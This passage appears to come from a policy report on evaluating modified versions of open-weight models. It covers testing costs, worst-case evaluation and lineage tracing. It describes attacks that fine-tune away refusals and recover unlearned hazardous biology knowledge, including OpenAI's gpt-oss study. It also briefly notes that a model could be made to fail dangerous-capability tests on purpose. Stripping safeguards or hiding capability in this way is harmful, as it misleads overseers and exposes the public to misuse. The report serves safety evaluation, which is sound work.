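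Another approach uses cryptography to have the computer produce a mathematical proof that a particular model generated an answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Newer systems may be faster, but these methods also require the operator to cooperate. Neither approach seems close to routine use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, collects evidence on what Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI offer. Its tables have no vendor entries for hardware-backed certificates or for cryptographic proofs of this kind.

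Voluntary reports would be more useful for finding honest mistakes. A hospital has good reason to check whether its software ignores a setting or mangles its prompts. OpenAI provides a compatibility test for gpt-oss, and Moonshot has released most of its checks for Kimi models. Moonshot's full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours, but one basic check of image handling takes five minutes. A hospital could run such tests with invented data, fix any faults, and report them to the developer without sending any patient records.

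## How many versions are there, and what would testing them all take?

Hugging Face had almost three million public model repositories in mid-2026, but nobody knows how many distinct versions they contain. A short automated test of every repository might cost less than $10 million. More thorough tests would cost roughly 100 to 3,000 times as much per model, and running the most demanding ones on every repository would need more experts than anyone could hire.

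### The public count

A repository is one model's page on Hugging Face, together with its files. The platform had 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's summer 2026 report. That is an increase of 530,000, or about 2,500 a day. The total had passed 3 million by the autumn report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), another Chinese news article.

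凤凰网 also reports about two million new Hugging Face repositories in the first ten months of 2026, but this figure presumably includes datasets and small web apps as well as models.

Alibaba's Qwen family has the most derivatives, with 151,448 by the summer report's count, which Constellation Research quotes. That is about 5 per cent of all model repositories, and roughly 180 to 210 more appeared each day from January to July. Google's models came second with 82,506.

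Alibaba claimed in a statement emailed to the press that Qwen has more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares this claim with Hugging Face's count and notes that Alibaba runs its own distribution platform, ModelScope. Hugging Face's count would miss derivatives shared only on ModelScope.

A looser definition could also explain most of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". If the same ratio held in the summer, the 151,448 derivatives would correspond to about 268,000 tagged models.

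Published counts can also be months out of date. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives the same 113,000 and 200,000 for mid-2025. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, the total would take six or seven months to rise from 113,000 to 151,448, so 113,000 fits the start of 2026 better than mid-2025 or March. By the autumn report, the total was over 170,000.

### Why repositories are neither versions nor copies

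Some repositories add nothing new to test because they contain an exact duplicate of a file or the same weights converted to another format. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Their makers had fine-tuned, quantized or reformatted them, or adapted them to particular hardware. Fine-tuning creates a new version, but a change of format alone may leave every weight the same. Checksums would identify exact duplicates but not format conversions, because the files' contents differ.

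Many other repositories contain models that don't produce language. The intermediaries that Longpre and colleagues describe include makers of artistic adapters. An evaluator looking for dangerous chemistry knowledge could skip an adapter that makes pictures look like watercolours.

One repository can contain several versions. A GGUF repository often offers the same model at many levels of precision, each in its own file. If one in five of the 151,448 Qwen repositories held ten such files and the rest held one, they would contain about 424,000 versions, before removing any duplicates. The public count also leaves out private repositories and versions that never leave their makers' computers.

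Download figures don't show how many copies of a model exist. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so one person or automated program can generate many downloads. Some file formats and downloads of whole repositories can lead to double counting. A company may also download a model once and copy it to a thousand of its own machines.

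The repository count is therefore only a rough estimate of the number of versions, but it is good enough to show which kinds of test someone could feasibly run on all of them.

### What four kinds of test would cost

The following estimates assume one test of one version in each repository:

- **A short automated benchmark** uses one chip for an hour. At $3 per chip-hour, the rental price that Muennighoff and colleagues assumed for *s1*, it costs $3. A model with a few billion parameters can answer thousands of short questions in that time.
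- **An agent evaluation** has the model carry out 100 tasks of several steps each, using tools. 凤凰网 gives an average cost of $3.99 per task for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. At that price, 100 tasks cost $399.
- **A test that includes fine-tuning** makes five modified versions and runs the agent evaluation on each. If each fine-tune costs $21, as in *s1*, the total is $2,100. This leaves out the cost of preparing the training data.
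- **Expert red-teaming** has specialists try to draw out harmful abilities or behaviour by hand. Two people working for a week, or 80 hours in total, cost $8,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

| Test | Cost per version | All 151,448 Qwen derivatives | New Qwen derivatives, per day | All 2.96 million repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short benchmark | $3 | $450,000 | $540–630 | $8.9 million |
| Agent evaluation | $399 | $60 million | $72,000–84,000 | $1.2 billion |
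| Test with fine-tuning | $2,100 | $318 million | $378,000–441,000 | $6.2 billion |
| Expert red-teaming | $8,000 | $1.2 billion | $1.4–1.7 million | $23.7 billion |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. GLM-5.3 is much larger than a typical derivative, so an agent evaluation of a small model should cost less. The price of the short benchmark is too low for the largest models. Moonshot's full set of checks for Kimi models takes 240 chip-hours, which would cost $720 at the same rental price. However, small models, with fewer than a billion parameters, account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻.

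A large company or a government could still afford to run a short benchmark on every version, at $8.9 million for the existing repositories and about $7,500 a day for new ones. An agent evaluation of every Qwen derivative would also cost less than training a single leading model, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

More precise results would cost much more, though. GLM-5.3 solves 69% of the agent tasks on DeepSWE. At that success rate, a 100-task test has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Halving the error would take 400 tasks, which would raise the cost of testing all the Qwen derivatives from $60 million to about $240 million. Testing each version in three set-ups would triple that cost.

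A shortage of experts limits red-teaming more than money does. Red-teaming the existing Qwen derivatives for 80 hours each would take 12.1 million hours, or about 6,700 years of full-time work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. Keeping up with new derivatives would require between 2,900 and 3,400 full-time experts. Few people understand both a dangerous field, such as virology, and how to test a language model, and training more takes years.

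Spending the same 80 hours on each model is realistic for the models at the root of these families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) focuses on about 1,500 mainline open models that much of the rest of the ecosystem builds on. Red-teaming all of them would take 120,000 hours, or 67 people working for a year.

Evaluators could also choose derivatives by subject. 凤凰网 reports about 14,800 releases of scientific models between 1 January and 20 November 2026, up from about 6,200 in the same period of 2025. General benchmarks are least informative about specialist models like these. Red-teaming each of them would still occupy about 660 people for a year, and would miss a dangerous model whose maker had labelled it as something else.

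### Keeping up with new uploads

A one-off test of everything on Hugging Face would soon be incomplete, because people upload between 7,600 and 8,800 new Qwen derivatives every six weeks. According to Hugging Face's spring report, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. If the queue for testing were longer than six weeks, many results would arrive after most users had moved on to another model.

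Uploading also takes less and less human effort. According to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026. This figure may include datasets and apps as well as models. Evaluators can automate their work too, but only for tests that don't depend on an expert's judgement.

Even an automated benchmark needs some human attention. A low score may come from a broken fine-tune or merely from a faulty chat template, and someone has to work out which. If one in ten Qwen derivatives needed 15 minutes of checking, that would add about 3,800 hours, or a year's work for two people. That workload is manageable, but an evaluator who skipped the checks would record some capable models as harmless.

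### How rare errors become thousands of false alarms

Suppose a test for dangerous ability wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless models. That would be a good error rate for testing a single model. If all 2.96 million repositories held harmless models, the test would produce 29,600 false alarms, and the 2,500 repositories added each day would produce another 25 a day. If an expert needed one eight-hour day to check each alarm, checking the first 29,600 would take about 130 years of full-time work.

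The proportion of alarms that are real depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose one model in a thousand is dangerous, and the test catches 90 per cent of them. A second test with the same error rates could then examine only the flagged models:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 2,960 | 2,957,040 | – |
| Flagged by the first test | 2,664 | 29,570 | 8% |
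| Flagged by both tests | 2,398 | 296 | 89% |

After the first test, 11 out of 12 flagged models would be harmless. Publishing the list at that point would damage the reputations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and users might learn to ignore the warnings. After the second test, most of the flagged models would be dangerous.

Testing in two stages is also much cheaper. Running the $399 agent evaluation on the 32,234 models that the first test flagged would cost about $13 million, compared with $1.2 billion to run it on all repositories.

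The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. But a harmless model for teaching biology might set off both tests because of its extensive knowledge of biology, so the second test would remove fewer false alarms than the table shows. The two stages together would also miss 562 dangerous models, about one in five. Lowering the threshold for an alarm would catch more of them but would also cause more false alarms.

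### How much can shorter tests save?

Most of the cost of running a benchmark depends on the number of questions, so evaluators can save money by asking fewer, but the result is less precise. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. For a model that scores 60 per cent, cutting the test from 2,500 questions to 50 reduces the computing by 98 per cent but raises the standard error from about 1 percentage point to about 6.9.

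An evaluator who mainly wants to find the strongest models can ask every model a few questions and give more only to those that score best. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 models on 2,500 questions, which required at least 5 million answers if every model answered every question. Asking 2,000 models 50 questions each, then giving the best 500 another 250 and the best 100 of those the remaining 2,200, would take 445,000 answers, about 9 per cent as many. The final 100 models would still have answered all 2,500 questions.

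This approach can eliminate the wrong models. A fine-tune with one exceptional skill may have a mediocre average and drop out in the first round. The first round may not test the skill at all. If 1 per cent of the questions test it, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. Shortened tests are therefore better at finding generally strong models than narrow dangerous abilities. An evaluator looking for such an ability needs a short test devoted to it.

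Adaptive tests choose each question according to the model's previous answers. A correct answer leads to a harder question, so the test can skip those that are far too easy. This works best when roughly the same questions are difficult for all models. Fine-tuning on a single subject can change which questions are difficult for a model, which may then answer hard questions in its speciality but fail easy ones elsewhere.

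Evaluators can also use fewer questions if they give a derivative the same ones as its original. Suppose both models score 60 per cent on 200 questions but get different results on 12 per cent of them, with each model right on half of those. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.12/200), or 2.4 percentage points. With separate sets of 200 questions it would be 4.9 points, so separate sets would have to be four times as large to give the same precision. Comparing individual answers may also reveal a new speciality that the average hides.

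A test that stays the same is easy to cheat on. A developer can train on the questions, and someone who tries hundreds of merges can publish only the one that scores best. Such selection may explain part of merged models' success on the Open LLM Leaderboard. With only 50 questions, luck would have a larger effect on which merge scores best. A developer could also make a model fail a test of dangerous ability on purpose, so evaluators would need to keep some of the questions secret and replace them regularly.

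### Who should do the testing?

The person who modifies a model is in the best position to test it. The original developer may never hear of the derivative, and a hosting platform has the file but often knows little about how it was made. However, many people who modify models are hobbyists who couldn't pay for an agent evaluation, let alone 80 hours of expert work.

A law could exempt small modifications by setting a threshold for computing. Suppose it required testing only from those whose modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

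operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training an original model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the whole model on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 500,000 times below the threshold. The modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Merging and quantization usually involve no training.

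Such a rule would exempt nearly all the derivatives on Hugging Face. That would spare hobbyists a lot of work, but it would also miss many changes that matter. The amount of computing used is a reasonable measure of how much a modifier can afford, but it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. For example, the *s1* fine-tune and the fine-tuning that weakened Llama 2's refusals would both fall far below the threshold.

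A threshold based on the change in behaviour would be more accurate, but whoever modified the model would have to test it to find out whether the law required a test. The subject of the training data would be easier to check. For example, a regulator could require a test of any fine-tune trained on virology papers, however small. This rule would still miss fine-tunes trained on harmless-looking data that weakens refusals.

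Hugging Face could instead run a short benchmark on every new upload, whether from a hobbyist or a company. At $3 per upload, this would cost about $2.7 million a year. Hugging Face could use the results to warn users about broken files, and could include a set of harmful requests in the test to detect weakened refusals. Anyone who wanted to avoid the test could share the model on another platform.

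## Can testing the original show the most that its modified versions could do?

Testing the original can show only part of what its modified versions could do. Before a release, evaluators can modify the model themselves, as a determined user might, and test the result. This worst-case evaluation often reveals abilities that a test of the unmodified model misses. But its best score is only a minimum, because someone with better methods, other data or more money may later exceed it.

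### The highest capability within a budget

A worst-case evaluation replaces thousands of questions about individual derivatives with one question about the original. How capable could a version become if somebody spent a given amount on modifying it? In symbols:

M(b) = max C(θ′), over all versions θ′ that someone can reach from θ at a cost of b or less

Here θ stands for the released weights, θ′ for a modified version, and C for that version's capability at a chosen task in the best available set-up. The budget, b, covers computing, data and skilled labour. A sum of money represents it only roughly, because a well-funded group may still lack a specialist it needs, such as a virologist.

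M(b) can't fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget still pays for everything a smaller one did. With no budget, it equals the original's capability. Someone with hundreds of millions of dollars could overwrite the weights and train a leading model from scratch, and M(b) would then not depend on the released model at all. An estimate of M(b) is therefore of little use without a stated budget.

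Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user. Ordinary users run a model unmodified, perhaps with published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its refusals. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine. Professional teams can fully retrain it and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's.

Evaluators should set the budget in M(b) by the most capable group likely to share its work, even if the typical user could never afford it, rather than estimate M(b) separately for each group. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and upload the result. Ordinary users can then download that version at almost no cost.

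### Why the best attempt is only a minimum

Suppose evaluators make five modified versions, which solve 41, 48, 52, 50 and 46 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. Once they have confirmed the top score on fresh tasks, they can conclude that M(b) is at least 52 per cent, because they have built a version that reaches it. The five results don't rule out a sixth version that would solve 70 per cent. To show that M(b) is no higher than 52 per cent, the evaluators would need an argument covering every version within the budget, including those made by methods nobody has tried. No one has a practical way to prove this for a large language model.

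Making more attempts helps evaluators, but slowly. Suppose 2 per cent of serious attempts to modify a model would take it past 70 per cent. If evaluators made 20 independent attempts, there would be a 67 per cent chance that none of them succeeded (0.98²⁰). If other people made 200 attempts after the release, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one did. Evaluators can improve their odds by starting with methods that have worked before, but people who modify the model after its release can do the same.

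A worst-case evaluation can prove that a model is dangerous, since one modified version that crosses a danger threshold is enough, but it cannot prove that the model is safe. If no version crosses the threshold, the evaluators have learned only that their own methods could not push the model past it.

Standard tests of prompts and answers give only a lower bound on the worst case, as Tse and colleagues write. Testing a fine-tuned version also gives a lower bound, though usually a higher and more useful one, so their claim that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" is too strong. Elsewhere they say that risk assessment should track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. That describes M(b) well, but simulations give only lower bounds on it.

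They also recommend stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, which allows for some of the error. It is hard to say how large the margin should be. If the danger threshold were 70 per cent and the best attempt reached 52, the 18-point gap might still be too small, since the *s1* fine-tune raised a model's score on competition mathematics by 23 points for about $21 of computing.

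### What fine-tuning reveals that prompting misses

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) directly compared modifying a model to prompting it. They used eight unlearning methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology. Eight versions from each method, plus one that other researchers had published, gave them 65 models.

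They tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five used only prompts, while the other six changed the model's weights or its internal activity. The biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, served as the measure. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. These are the results for the original and for the best version from four of the methods:

| Model | Before any attack | Best prompting attack | Best modification |
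|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that the RR version knew almost nothing about the subject. But most of the knowledge was still in its weights, and fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer brought it back. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning well, but it scored 12 out of 100 for written conversation, compared with 78 for the original, so few people would want to use it.

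On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompting attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed its own prompting attack, whose details most of the team did not know. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning offers a conservative estimate of what unfamiliar prompting attacks might achieve. Simulated tampering therefore gives something like an upper bound only on prompting, not on other people's modifications. Even that bound can fail. On the original model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompting attack reached 75 per cent and the best modification 71.

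The experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning uncovers suppressed knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about how much new ability fine-tuning can add, because the models could answer the questions before unlearning. All the models came from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

They also found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked on different models. If other models show something similar, worst-case evaluation could take less work, because an evaluator would learn more from a few very different attacks than from dozens of similar ones. But the patterns come from known attacks and can't rule out a new kind.

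### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a worst-case evaluation before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They focused on gpt-oss-120b's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a dangerous level in that area.

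The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with access to a computer terminal.

They wanted to know whether the result would reach "High", a risk level in OpenAI's safety rules. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For comparison, they tested o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For biology, they also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

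One biology test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. The modified version scored higher than the estimated level for human experts, about 20 per cent. A developer who published only the first result would have greatly understated what the weights could do.

The modified model stayed below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss.

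The exception was a new test based on 52 laboratory protocols that experts had used and that nobody could find online. Both the released and modified versions of gpt-oss beat the other open models on this test by a statistically significant margin. This result deserves some weight because no model could have memorised the protocols.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those skills, so training on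 security problems added little.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional set if it had 367 tries at each challenge. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably be noticed long before the 367th. The same weights can therefore be much more dangerous in one situation than in another, even without further modification.

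OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after robust fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

### How much the gpt-oss result can support

The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was not an outlier in mid-2025, but weaker evidence of how capable anyone could make the model.

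SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further automated tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results are a little less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, in which o3 was mostly ahead. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also gave feedback on the study. OpenAI did not release the modified versions, so other researchers can't retest them.

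Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their training data were limited, left out some skills, and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Each reason suggests that M(b) was higher than the scores they measured.

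They didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, which favoured gpt-oss in the comparison. A rival that still did better was almost certainly more capable. The study therefore also underestimated what people could already do with the rivals, so gpt-oss probably added less risk than the scores suggest.

Comparing each new release with existing models can also miss a gradual rise in capability. If each release is two points more capable than the last, none looks like a significant step, but after ten releases the best open model is 20 points more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High in this way, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk.

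Judging absolute risk requires a threshold, and the study gives readers little information about where it lies. OpenAI decides whether a model is High by weighing test results together with threats, safeguards and other considerations, so no single score marks the boundary. Readers know that the company placed gpt-oss below the threshold, but not by how much. They would need to know that distance because the true maximum may be higher than the best attempt.

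OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, but it used a training system that few outsiders could match and published far more detail than most developers do.

### How often developers test modified versions

Casper and colleagues checked what developers had reported about the safety of their models. They selected the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released general-purpose models in 2025. For each, they examined the documentation of its most downloaded 2025 model family, as of 15 October.

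| Model family | Developer | What the documentation says about choosing training data for safety | Tests of modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | Not mentioned |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | Not mentioned |
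| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | Not mentioned |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | Not mentioned |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Of the ten model families, only gpt-oss came with tests of modified versions, and none of the families' documents mentioned training designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have done things they did not report, and they did not judge the quality of what was reported. But an unpublished test does not help users judge how far to trust a model's safeguards.

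*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, proposes four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights. It then checks 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

The two reviews used different criteria, so the difference between 1 in 10 and 1 in 37 is not evidence that practice got worse. The reviews are also not fully independent, because Stephen Casper is an author of both. Still, both found that evaluation suited to open weights was rare, and anyone can check the first review against the public documents.

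Not every release needs a test on the scale of OpenAI's. Tse and colleagues suggest evaluating open models most intensively if they surpass the best closed ones, and using simpler checks for models well below that level. The lack of a worst-case test matters far more for a leading model than for one small enough to run on a phone.

GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from Z.AI, belongs in the first group or close to it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it on cybersecurity.

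If a model refuses nothing, an evaluator doesn't need to remove refusals, and an ordinary test comes closer to measuring the model's real ability. But the test still doesn't measure what specialist training could add. SaferAI's result is therefore a worrying lower bound on GLM-5.2's capability, and it doesn't show how much higher the maximum might be.

Z.AI's position has changed since GLM-4.5. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI says developers should treat worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step" for an open-weight release. It also describes how Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

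A shared toolkit would make such tests easier to run and compare. *TamperBench* (2026) combines ways of modifying a model, proposed defences, and standard tests of the result. It measures both how readily a modified model complies with harmful requests and how much general ability it keeps. The second measure matters because a model that complies with everything but can no longer reason poses little threat. However, general benchmarks cannot replace specialist tests like OpenAI's.

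Casper and colleagues note that no toolkit yet covers everything a user might do to a model. Most research is on fine-tuning, with much less on merging, quantization and pruning (removing some of a model's weights). Results also depend on details such as the training examples and the size of each adjustment, so two teams can test the same safeguard and reach opposite conclusions.

### How an estimate goes out of date

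M(b) can rise every year even though the weights of a released model never change. The simplest reason is that computing can get cheaper. If its price halves, a budget of $1 million pays for modifications that used to cost $2 million.

People also find better ways to use the same weights. Epoch AI's tracking page, *Open-weight models*, lists a report from 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at a small fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues had assumed for gpt-oss. Just over a year earlier, every model in OpenAI's study had failed the simulated network tests unless it had hints. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but reassuring cybersecurity results clearly need to be reported with the date of the test.

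New tools can raise a model's maximum capability without changing its weights. A model that fails a long task because it loses track of its progress may succeed with new software that keeps notes and divides up the work. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such software improved performance, and list their own basic tools as a limitation of their study.

Better training data will also appear, since each new generation of models can write better examples for fine-tuning older ones. People will have more fine-tuned versions to merge with the release, and a merged model can outscore every model that went into it.

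Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change in a model's training data, training methods, tools or form of release. This is sensible, but it mainly covers changes that the developer makes. For an open-weight model, outside developments such as a new fine-tuning method or a sharp fall in prices may be reasons to test again. A later test can still help the developer decide whether to release its next model.

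A published estimate would be more useful if it included its conditions, as in "at least 52 per cent, for up to $1 million, with the tools available in November 2026". Readers would then know when to stop relying on it, which they can't tell from "below the danger threshold".

### Does filtering the training data lower the maximum?

Developers can try to reduce M(b) by training the finished model to resist tampering or by keeping dangerous material out of its original training data.

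The first approach has a poor record. Casper and colleagues note that designers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in Che and colleagues' experiment.

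Filtering seems to work better because fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a model that never learned a subject has to be taught it. The main study in favour is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Casper and colleagues cite as evidence that filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological threats and withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues also conclude that filtered models resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks.

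Casper and Kyle O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review that praises it, so the praise is not an independent check. Casper and colleagues also point out that running thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material may be harder, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

Filtering mainly makes a dangerous capability harder to reach. A hobbyist with $50 and no specialist texts may no longer be able to reach it, while a well-funded team with a biologist still could. Filtering is still useful because there are far more such hobbyists than such teams. But a team that succeeds can upload its version, and hobbyists can then use it without the texts.

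The evidence against filtering comes from gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the model's training data, but did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing and compared them on biology. Gpt-oss should have done worse if the reduction had worked, but the two performed about equally well.

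This is a weak test of filtering in general, because halving a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from, and the two models may have differed in other ways. But it does show that even after a developer says it has reduced the hazardous material, someone still has to measure whether the model lacks the knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that since removing half the biology data made so little difference, restoring it might not help an adversary much. They also say that restoring it could raise the model's ability further. They didn't try restoring the data, so both are guesses.

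Filtering training data is harder in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer could leave out most papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. But repairing a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, so a model without that knowledge would be worse at programming and at defending systems.

Even a well-filtered model can use information that someone gives it, such as the textbook in the earlier example. A model with no knowledge of a subject may be worse at finding the right textbook, as a novice would be. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had tested this directly in large models. One unlearning method stopped a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, but tampering undid the protection.

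An evaluator therefore needs to test a filtered model with access to relevant documents, and again after training it on them. Testing the model only as released would measure how much information the developer left out, but a determined user would start by restoring that information.

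## How can modified versions be traced and sampled?

Evaluators can often trace a modified model to its base model by comparing their weights, even if its maker never named the base. They can then test a sample of the public versions to estimate how common a problem is among them. But a sample is likely to miss dangerous versions if there are only a few, and neither method works for unpublished versions.

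### What uploaders declare

On Hugging Face, someone who uploads a modified model can name its parent in a field called base_model and say whether the new version is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. Anyone can then assemble these entries into family trees that show each model's lineage, the chain of earlier versions behind it. Laufer and colleagues' tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. Of the 146 derivatives, 18 are direct children of IBM's original, so an evaluator who looked only at those would miss the other 128.

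The field for a model's parent is optional, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the Model Atlas, a map of the platform by Horwitz and colleagues, which found that over 60 per cent of models list no parent. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, also searched other parts of each record, such as adapters' configuration data. It found a valid link for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29 per cent, leaving 71 per cent without one.

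The other 71 per cent include both models trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare, and derivatives whose parent was not recorded. Nobody knows how many there are of each. Missing records are probably most common in later generations, since Laufer and colleagues found that documentation tends to get shorter with each generation.

A declared parent can also be false. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone may disguise a model derived from stolen weights, or claim credit for another developer's model by presenting a close relative as its parent.

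### How weights reveal a parent

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to any unrelated model. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a 4-bit version of it, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

This comparison needs matrices of the same size. A coarser method measures how widely the weights vary in each layer, from first to last, and correlates the resulting curves for two models. In July 2025, an anonymous group used this method to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. The correlation was 0.927, but such a score means little without scores for unrelated models. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with those scores, which were roughly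 0.3 to 0.7.

Casper and colleagues cite two teams that developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Such a test can rely on the fact that a network's units, the small components that make up each layer, have no natural order. If two networks started from separate random weights, chance determined which unit ended up in which position. A tester can measure how well the two models' units match position by position, then measure again after each of 999 random shuffles of one model's units. If the unshuffled order gives the best match of all 1,000, independently trained models would produce that result with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

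That is strong evidence about one suspicious pair of models, but applying the same standard across 2.96 million repositories would produce about 3,000 false matches for every base model tested.

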